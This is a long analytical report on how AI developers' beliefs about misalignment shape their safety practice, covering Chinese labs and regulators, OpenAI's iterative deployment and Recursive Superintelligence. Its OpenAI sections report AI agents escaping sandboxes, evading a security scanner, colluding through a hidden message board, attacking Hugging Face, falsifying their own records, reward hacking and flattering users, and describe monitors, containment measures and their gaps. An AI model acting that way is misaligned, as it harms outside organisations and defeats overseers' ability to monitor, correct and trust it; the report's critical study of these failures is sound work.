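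Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the views of three more senior figures. Zhang Bo helped establish AI research at Tsinghua in 1978. In a 2022 speech, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines neared human intelligence, but had already lost it while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He thinks intelligence and control conflict because an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative, which is nearly the opposite of what LeCun believes. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells products for securing AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

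Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research nonprofit that was among the first in China to build large language models. He wrote about machines surpassing the human brain as early as 2015 and signed the 2023 letter. In 2025 he said that the right response to danger was to build stronger shields, not to blunt the spear, but Logogram notes that his academy has produced little safety research.

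Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has done more about his worries. He argues for an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance equally, so that a graph of one against the other would be a line at 45 degrees. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an assessment guided by this law, covers the risk of systems getting out of control. But Logogram finds that SafeWork-R1, which Zhou presents as a move toward building safety in from the start, does not obviously differ from models trained in the usual way.

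These warnings could be a performance for foreigners, but Logogram thinks this unlikely because the scientists made most of them in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. Some speakers may still want to look farsighted. The more serious limit of this evidence is that none of the four decides what Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai trains and releases.

### What company leaders say and leave unsaid

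Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute says that Zhang and the company's chief scientist, Tang Jie, have both acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks. Their position is much closer to Musk's than to Mensch's, and like Musk, they keep building more powerful models. A developer can consistently support a ban that would apply to everyone and still compete until one exists.

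Until recently, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said very little in public. One of his researchers, Chen Deli, told a state-backed conference in 2025 that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. Chen expected AI to free people from work completely and to "shake society to its core" in doing so. His warning was about job loss rather than misalignment, since a perfectly obedient AI could also put everyone out of work. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University, wrote in September 2026 that Liang and Tang Jie had both recently spoken about AGI and stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment.

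Alibaba's leaders rarely discuss extreme risks. Wang Jian, who founded its cloud business, signed a 2024 declaration that urged countries to cooperate on AI's risks, and in February 2026 he joined a UN scientific panel on AI, according to *AI Safety in China #26* by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization. But Wang has run a government-founded research laboratory since 2023 and sits on the panel in a personal capacity, so his opinions are poor evidence of what Alibaba's current managers think.

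A developer's silence about misalignment risk is weak evidence that it dismisses the risk, especially in China. The Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to deal with the media without approval. The blog New Savanna (2026) quotes a New York Times article suggesting that officials may be silencing people who are pessimistic about AI, because the government promotes it as a source of economic growth. Chen's speech shows that some pessimism is allowed. Still, a DeepSeek executive who worried about misalignment might say no more in public than one who thought it was science fiction. The institute's collection of leaders' statements contains no denials like Mensch's from Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

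### Promises, papers and grades

In December 2024 DeepSeek and other Chinese developers signed a joint set of safety commitments. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) saw the pledge as a sign that Chinese and American companies were moving closer together. A July 2025 update includes commitments to prepare for emergencies, explain models' abilities and limits, and take part in international discussions of AI safety. One of the index's reviewers dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". By June 2026 Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had all signed the commitments, but none had published a safety framework of its own.

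The table compares the three companies with Anthropic. Its paper counts come from the Future of Life Institute and cover technical research up to May 2026 that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misalignment or misuse.

| Company | Leaders' public position on extreme risks | Safety papers | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Need to prepare; ban superintelligence for now | 0 | D | D− |
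| Alibaba Cloud | Rarely mentioned | 4 | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | Almost silent until 2026 | 0 | D | F |
| Anthropic | Frequent warnings | 46 | C+ | C+ |

Alibaba says the least about extreme risks of the Chinese companies but has published the most research on them. The reviewers also praised it for being more open than similar companies about its models' tendency to misbehave. They mentioned an incident in which an Alibaba system acted without permission, and one reviewer judged that the company had "properly addressed" it. A company whose managers thought misalignment impossible would have little reason to measure it, except to please customers.

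A company with no papers in the count may still do safety work. Z.ai, the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey, reported that its Safety Center has more than ten technical staff. Their main task is product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules. Z.ai also said it manages the risk that models it uses internally will scheme against their developers. It reported keeping records of all internal use for at least 30 days, searching them for "unexpected attempts by AI", and having live monitoring that can edit suspicious output. It said it also has an internal strategy for existential risk, but has not published it.

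In the same survey, Z.ai endorsed the principle that developers should be careful about penalizing a model for undesired reasoning, because the model might learn to conceal it, a danger METR also pointed out. Outsiders cannot confirm that Z.ai follows the principle, but a developer that dismissed misalignment would have little reason to endorse it. Z.ai's poor grades are therefore probably due more to secrecy, money or competition than to dismissal of the risk.

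DeepSeek's record is harder to interpret. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models without publishing safety evaluations comparable to those for a rival model of similar ability. Yet DeepSeek does work on at least one form of misalignment. An October 2026 issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covers its methods for reducing reward hacking by agents, the kind of cheating that METR found in o3. Reward hacking also makes agents less useful to customers, so DeepSeek would have a reason to do this work whether or not it worried about misalignment.

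### What Chinese tests measure

In July 2025 CAICT rated 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It judged two to be high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that people without expertise got working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced tricks, the models refused less than 40% of the time. These poor results concern faulty code and misuse, so a model that deceived its developers could still have earned a good rating if it wrote sound code and refused to help hackers.

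In a November 2025 report, CAICT discussed models that resist alignment and ranked dangers by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It judged loss of control very severe but unlikely in the near term, and so rated it a "medium-low priority". It recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. In terms of the spending example above, CAICT claims only that *p* is small for now, not that *L* is small or that prevention is cheap. Unlike dismissal, this belief gives a developer a reason to spend more as its models improve.

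CAICT's priorities had already begun to change by February 2026, when it added self-awareness, deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark. However, the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the expanded benchmark, and it was unclear when the rest would follow. CAICT also usually leaves model names out of its published results, so customers and competitors cannot punish a company for a bad score. This gives skeptical developers one less reason to care about their scores.

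Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that tests models from several countries. Its first report, summarized in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, found that the highest risk score for loss of control rose 50% over a year, more than for cyberattacks (31%), biological risks (38%) or chemical risks (17%). The scores of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models for those last three risks rose early and then fell. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, Concordia's risk scores had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

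Chinese beliefs alone cannot explain this difference between misuse and loss of control, because the platform also covers American models. Developers that dismissed misalignment but worried about criminals would produce such a difference, but it may also arise because teaching a model to refuse a request for malware is easier than ensuring that it never deceives its developers. In China, the tests with published results have also dealt mostly with misuse and forbidden content, so even a developer with no opinion about misalignment would work on those first.

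### A delayed release and a new department

In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model almost as good at hacking as the best American ones. The company listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. It restricted the most sensitive hacking features to vetted security partners and temporarily withheld the model's weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

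Z.ai gave something up by delaying the release, because developers compete for users partly by releasing good open models quickly. The delay is therefore better evidence of real concern than the 2024 pledge. But the concern was about what hackers could do with GLM-5.3, not what the model might do by itself. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also conceded it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. A delay gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities but does not give Z.ai that control.

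The previous model, GLM-5.2, was only a few months behind the best American models in ability but far behind them in safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Supporters of open models can fairly point out that openness was useful when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The leading American models refused to help because of their safeguards, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

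Also in August, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly created an "AI data and safety" department at the same level as its main AI research team. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) says that the department grew out of a data team, and describes its work as finding, generating, cleaning and checking data for ByteDance's models. Good data can make a model behave better, but despite the department's name, none of these tasks involves testing a model for aims its developers did not intend.

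### How state direction changes the role of belief

On July 17, 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". DigiChina calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. It also cautions that neither the speech nor other official signals make clear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as researchers use the word. In July, MIRI presented Xi's words as a warning that AI could escape human control, but its October update quoted them without that interpretation.

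Official documents had moved in this direction before Xi spoke. In September 2025, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework calls for strictly preventing losses of control that "could threaten the survival and development of humanity". Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing official concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models. TC260 created a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, in March 2026 and had issued a third version of the framework by September. That month, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk.

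The framework guides regulators and companies but does not bind them. Binding Chinese rules deal mainly with content, for example by requiring companies to label AI-generated material and remove anything illegal. The first national standards for generative AI security, published in 2025, concentrated on current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who studies China's AI rules, has said that the rules do not require regular attempts to break the most advanced models' safeguards. According to ChinAI's summary of her account, oversight depends mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government in time.

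A binding rule would make developers' private beliefs matter less. Suppose the law in the spending example required every developer to spend at least $20 million on preventing misalignment. A developer that puts the risk at 1% would spend $23 million anyway. One that thinks misalignment is practically impossible would otherwise spend nothing, but the law would make it spend $20 million, cutting the real remaining risk from 10% to about 1.4%. Without such a rule, the second developer's belief still sets its budget. Beijing has therefore done much more to limit the effect of private belief on what Chinese models may say than on how developers test for misalignment.

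The index's reviewers criticize Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for relying on the government, calling complete deference to official guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. They also write that the companies' grades largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership. The criticism is fair for misalignment, because the guidance includes little that anyone could check. It may be too harsh on Z.ai, which reports monitoring its own models for scheming. The companies may also tell regulators things that the reviewers never see.

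A company that defers to an official judgment is not necessarily dismissive, because it may have no view of its own about misalignment. Deference can also be safer than independence. In the earlier example, ten independent developers had about a 65% chance of including at least one dismissive leader. If all ten instead follow one official judgment with a 10% chance of being dismissive, the chance of carelessness is only 10%. But if that judgment is dismissive, all ten are careless, and no domestic competitor is testing for what the others missed.

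The government can also act quickly once it decides that a danger is real. After OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, spread rapidly in China in early 2026, several agencies issued warnings within weeks, including one about agents that misinterpret what their users want. Schaefer, in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, thinks Beijing is willing to slow model releases because it values AI's long-term development over a sprint to build the best model. So far it has not acted to slow open-weight releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

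### Real convergence or mostly talk

MIRI and other optimists believe that China and the West are coming to share the same fears about AI. MIRI has an interest in this conclusion, since the international halt it wants would be impossible without China. But Chinese research provides independent support. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* finds that Chinese papers on models that deceive people, copy themselves or behave better during tests closely resemble Western ones. Researchers would be unlikely to spend years on such work if they thought misalignment was impossible. Some may be following an international trend, though the same could be true of researchers in California.

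Doubters can point out that official concern has led to few requirements for companies, and that Chinese developers publish hardly any research on extreme risks. A ministry or a company can also use the word *anquan* to claim progress on safety when it has only improved censorship or data protection. Xi's speech does little to answer this objection, because he didn't name any test that developers must run or any result that would stop a release.

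Both sides have good evidence, but it concerns different people. The case for convergence is strong for scientists such as Zeng and Zhou and fairly strong for official frameworks, which now discuss threats to human survival. It is much weaker for the companies. Western developers' conduct also falls well short of their leaders' warnings, so a gap between words and practice does not show that Chinese developers are insincere. Z.ai has gone furthest, with its chief executive's signature, its internal monitoring and its delayed release, but the only burdensome step that outsiders can confirm was a precaution against hackers.

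## OpenAI and the belief that faults can be fixed after release

OpenAI does not dismiss misalignment. Its March 2025 statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, lists misaligned AI as one of three kinds of failure, along with human misuse and social disruption. In 2026 OpenAI repeated its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's call for "extreme caution". Fortune (2026) reported that the company also admitted it did not yet know how to safely reach fully self-improving AI that stays aligned.

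Like developers who dismiss misalignment risk, OpenAI has long relied on the belief that people can find a model's faults while it is in use and fix them before they do much harm. OpenAI's record is the best-documented test of that belief. This approach should work better at OpenAI than at a dismissive developer, because OpenAI is rich and looks for faults that a dismissive developer would not expect to find. But its models are among the most capable, so they can do more damage before anyone stops them.

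### The case for gradual release

OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden leap. A developer who believes this can prepare only by treating today's weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it at first held back its GPT-2 model. By 2025 it expected a series of systems instead, each somewhat more useful than the last. It now practices what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, studies what goes wrong and uses the lessons to make the next one safer.

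One argument for gradual release is that real use reveals faults that laboratories miss. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 conversations, a laboratory that tries 10,000 has about a 10% chance of seeing the fault, while a million conversations with customers will show it about ten times. Customers also ask for things that no tester thought of.

Small steps probably also limit how much more damage a new fault can do, because each model is only slightly more capable than the one before it and people have had time to adapt. But OpenAI is cautious about assuming "alignment by default", and it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The company also builds several layers of defense, so that a fault has to get through all of them to cause an accident.

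Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply similar reasoning to society as a whole in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, because organizations have to change how they work before they can use it. They argue that nobody would trust a system with important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones, so a system that followed orders too literally would fail early, when its mistakes would do little harm. For the remaining risks, they recommend resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit harm, for example through monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving a system access only to what it needs. They reject the opposite strategy of letting only a few organizations control powerful AI, because one failure there could affect everybody.

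This argument is better than a promise to fix things later, because resilience costs money in advance and does not require the developer to catch every fault. Its weak point is the assumption that important uses come late, since by 2026 OpenAI was running powerful agents on its own research computers before any customer had tried them.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, also argued that the company's statement biases it toward releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). He accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, so caution and gradual release were already compatible then. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz thought the statement mostly very good but strongly disagreed with several of its key assumptions.

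### Four conditions for repair

Repair after release works only if four conditions hold:

1. The fault shows itself in the model's behavior.
2. Somebody notices it in time.
3. The developer can withdraw or change the model.
4. People can undo the harm it has already done.

A chatbot running on the developer's own servers usually meets the third condition and often meets the others. The table shows what happens in three harder cases.

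| Condition | Open-weight model | Model that behaves differently when tested | Use inside the company before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault shows itself | Usually holds | Fails in tests, may fail in early use | Holds for common faults, less so for rare ones |
| Somebody notices in time | Weaker, because the developer can't watch the copies | Weaker, because good test results are reassuring | Depends on the company's own monitoring |
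| The developer can withdraw the model | Fails | Holds | Holds unless the model escapes |
| People can undo the harm | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm | Weaker if the model can reach important systems |

OpenAI acknowledges part of the problem with open-weight models. It writes that before sharing a model's weights, a company should consider how a malicious person could modify the model.

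Gradual release can help with a model that recognizes tests, because the fault may first appear in real work. But if the model behaves well whenever little is at stake, each small step in the release will make the developer more confident without making the model safer.

Internal use fits OpenAI's strategy least well because it comes before the first public release. Few people are watching the model, all of them work for the developer, and the model may have more access than any customer would give it. At OpenAI, models in general use by staff can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and computing systems, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

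Repair works only if all four conditions hold at once. If each holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, repair works about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). In the earlier spending example, a developer that saw a 10% risk of losing $10 billion spent $46 million on prevention. If a successful repair removes the whole loss and a failed one removes none of it, a 66% chance of repair lowers the best budget only to about $35 million. The best budget falls to zero only when repair works at least 99% of the time, which requires each condition to hold about 99.75% of the time.

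### The flattering GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had intended none of this, so it was a case of misalignment, though a fairly mild one. A week later the company published an explanation of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

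The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of what the model remembered about each user. It also added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Some invented scores show how this can happen. The main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, so training on that signal alone favors honesty. People who press the buttons give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If training weights both signals equally, the honest answer averages 6.5 and the flattering one 7.5, so the model learns to flatter.

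The update passed OpenAI's automated tests of behavior, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some of the expert testers who talked with the model said it felt slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed the danger of flattery, but no release test measured it. The company released the update because of the good test and trial results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. Brundage had warned about this kind of choice seven weeks earlier.

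OpenAI finished withdrawing the flattering model about four days after its full release. The company watched the new version for two days, and late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process. It promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when the evidence was not numerical. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release and decided to give more weight to feedback from people who test a model by talking to it.

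The repair worked because the fault was obvious, customers complained at once, and OpenAI controlled every copy of the model and still had the old version. Most of the harm was probably slight, though someone who left a job on the model's advice could not simply get the job back.

The small trial of the flattering version of ChatGPT failed as a test, and its failure shows a weakness in gradual release. It was the kind of cautious step that OpenAI recommends, but it gave the wrong result because people liked the flattery. The full release changed the model's abilities only slightly but exposed far more people to it. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and a large share of them probably encountered the flattering version before OpenAI withdrew it.

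### Repair before release

In 2026 OpenAI used the same approach inside the company, on a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes faults that existing tests had missed but that appeared when a limited group of employees used the model. Older models usually stopped when they reached the edge of their sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way out.

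In one case, employees told the model to report its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the task instructions said to post them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way through the sandbox and posted them there. In another case, a security scanner blocked an action, and the model got around it through steps that each looked acceptable alone. It wrote in its notes that it was evading the scanner.

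OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be minor. It then restored access for a limited group.

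This is good evidence for learning in small steps, since the faults came to light among a few employees rather than millions of customers. It also shows how easily the fourth condition can fail. OpenAI quickly removed the public post, but other people had already seen the method and built on it, and six later records in a public contest cite it. The method was useful and its release did no harm, but a stolen password would have been just as hard to take back.

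OpenAI's view of what was minor is also open to question. One missed action was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it failed only because it timed out. Mowshowitz praised the pause and the new safeguards, but thought OpenAI did not grasp how serious the situation was. He complained that people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when the misalignment interferes with a planned use.

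In its account, published on July 20, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious evasion of safeguards in employees' use of this model since they regained access. A week before publication, its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a separate research evaluation.

### The July break-in

The evaluation measured hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could see everything the models could do, and nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

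Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some were mistakenly given exercises that had no solution. These agents looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for each other on a shared internal service. Over five days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their task.

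OpenAI thought it had already repaired this fault. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company discovered agents had compromised the same service after they overloaded it on July 4. By July 6 OpenAI had cleared the agents' message board and closed the security hole they were using, but on July 8 other agents set up a new board.

The first repair closed a security hole but did not remove the models' tendency to cheat, and the agents found another way to communicate. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents. By contrast, when GPT-4o flattered users, OpenAI removed the tendency itself by restoring the old version.

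OpenAI was poorly equipped to notice the new board in time because its monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models used tools. The agents were also studying how to change the records of their own actions, and METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents did this because they thought the scorer would check whether they had solved each exercise honestly. As far as METR could tell, the scorer did not check, so an agent could have passed by cheating, and OpenAI would have recorded it as a skilled hacker.

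The scale of the attack came out late too. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that people outside the company believed one or two agents were involved until METR reported in late August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had also broken into four other services that OpenAI did not name. None of these organizations had agreed to take part in an experiment, and OpenAI could not undo the attacks on them by switching off its agents. California sued OpenAI in November over this and other escapes.

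OpenAI may have been warned well before July. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that, after models escaped in earlier tests, the company was told its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. If so, OpenAI had the information it needed, as it did when testers felt uneasy about GPT-4o. A developer can meet all four conditions for repair and still fail to fix a fault because it decides not to act.

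METR's findings have limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and warn that the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, although METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It did not examine OpenAI's planned remedies, so its report cannot show whether the second repair was better than the first.

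### Two pauses and a shelved model

On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen and attack its own research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while it looked for more evidence that the models were aligned.

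The break-in was one reason for the pause. The other was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The framework already required safeguards during development for any model at that level, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. So on paper, OpenAI had never relied only on fixing faults after release for its most dangerous models, though it was slower to put this into practice.

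Under the new rules, monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. AI developers rarely publish such estimates for safety measures.

The new monitoring had its first known serious test on September 20. A research model in training found a configuration error, gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors detected the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August, OpenAI had said that for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that class, the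 response was much slower than the rule required.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, found the cause and added two independent barriers. The incident did far less damage than the one in July. But OpenAI took longest to meet the withdrawal condition, which should be the easiest for a developer that runs the model on its own computers.

During this second pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. Beaumont attributes the delay to concerns that the company's own researchers had raised. OpenAI had released a model in April 2025 despite its testers' unease, but this time it held back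 a finished one. The cases are not quite alike, because the evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much stronger.

On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally they would produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls the safety case an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

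### Has OpenAI moved from repair to prevention?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, collects the new rules. It divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by employees and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The table compares OpenAI's practices before the break-in and in November.

| | Before the July break-in | November 2026 |
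|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of internal tool use | Concentrated on the riskiest work | All of it |
| Internet access in research | Possible in some runs | None during frontier training |
| Evidence of alignment | Less required during training | Required throughout training |
| Time to stop a research model | No central target known | Within 35 seconds of an order |

Only the third row is about preventing misalignment. The others help OpenAI contain, notice or stop a misaligned model. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says that during research it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it depends mainly on containment and monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI does not claim its sandboxes are impossible to breach. It has its own models try to break out of them.

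OpenAI's shift to working on faults earlier is clearer than any shift from repairing them to preventing them. The company used to expect to learn a great deal from faults after release, and it now tries to catch more of them in training. This is a sensible response to the July break-in, which happened before any release. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to limit damage in advance, although they were thinking mostly of organizations that use AI, not a developer's own laboratory.

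*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources toward safety. Budgets would better show the balance between making models aligned and catching those that are not, but OpenAI has not published how much it spends on each. It does accept delays, and has said that the stricter demands for evidence slow down releases, according to EconoTimes.

Catching faults may also be getting harder. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But when testers told it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it sometimes could. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes the two trends as a seesaw. In a made-up example, an old model misbehaves 100 times and monitors miss 10% of the cases, while a new one misbehaves 50 times and monitors miss 30%. The number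 of unnoticed faults rises from 10 to 15, and a developer that relies on fixing faults after release should care most about that number.

Outside testing of OpenAI's models still comes late. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that some of it followed broad internal use. Their evidence ended in early June, before the break-in, but the November rules do not clearly change the order. 日本時事新聞 reports that the rules place testing by outside organizations at the stage of public release. By then, employees may already have connected the model to the company's code and messages. If the model had a hidden fault, outside testing would come too late to prevent the first harm.

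OpenAI has begun to fill this gap. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company and examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. In September, Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but safety researchers said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the program gives evaluators much less access. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, mostly those OpenAI has approved in advance.

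OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Outsiders still have more access than they had before. But an assessor who cannot talk freely to employees is less likely to hear from the next tester who thinks a model feels slightly off.

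## Recursive Superintelligence and the beliefs of later builders

When OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests in July 2026, people at the company were still choosing the experiments and could stop them. Recursive Superintelligence, a startup with offices in London and San Francisco, wants AI to take over most of that work. *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m* (Pratty, 2026) reports that its founders incorporated it in December 2025 and that it had about 20 people by April. It announced its plans in May. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) reports that investors, led by Google's venture fund GV and Greycroft, valued it at $4.65 billion.

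A later builder is a developer that reaches a dangerous level of capability after others have. Recursive may be one, or it may reach that level first, as it hopes to. Either way, it is early evidence of who is still entering the field and what they believe about misalignment.

### How the company expects AI to improve itself

According to Amazon (2026), Recursive's system proposes an idea for improving an AI model, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. The method imitates evolution, which Recursive describes on its home page as building up an archive of "interestingly different discoveries", each of which can become the starting point for others. Researchers call such a search open-ended because it has no final goal. The company plans to automate AI research first, then other sciences.

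The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* noted that Recursive had published no concrete technical results when it launched. By late July, its system had set records on three benchmarks, including NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Amazon announced that Recursive would spend $410 million on Amazon's cloud computers over several years. Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, said that as its research loops run autonomously, "that advantage will compound".

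Faults could also compound. If a self-improving system found a way to cheat, as o3 did in METR's test, it would record the trick in its archive as a success, and hundreds of later experiments might build on it before anyone checked. There is no evidence that this has happened at Recursive, but a company that takes people out of the process loses those most likely to notice such a fault.

### Socher's case against the fear of extinction

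Socher was chief scientist at the software company Salesforce and founded the search company You.com. He told the interview site Thought Economics that it is "totally unclear" why more intelligence would make a machine want to kill everyone. He also argued that a superintelligent system would know it needs people to maintain its servers. He finds it silly to imagine that a machine clever enough to wipe out humanity to make paperclips would fail to see that nobody would be left to buy them.

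Socher considers a virus the best case for the other side, but thinks people using AI would be more likely to build one than AI acting alone. A virus that kills at once can't spread far, so the attackers would need one that infects everybody quietly and then turns deadly. Socher argues that if AI could design such a virus, the many people who want to prevent an attack would have far more resources than the few who want to attack, and could use the same technology to make a vaccine against all such viruses.

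Socher argues more generally that attackers have traditionally had the advantage because they need to succeed only once, while defenders have to be right every time. He assumes that any system, human or computer, has a fixed number of ways in, and that AI will push the cost of trying each one toward zero. Defenders can then have an AI try every possible attack on their own systems and fix each weakness it finds. He therefore expects several superintelligent systems, held by different people, to bring the risk of catastrophe close to zero.

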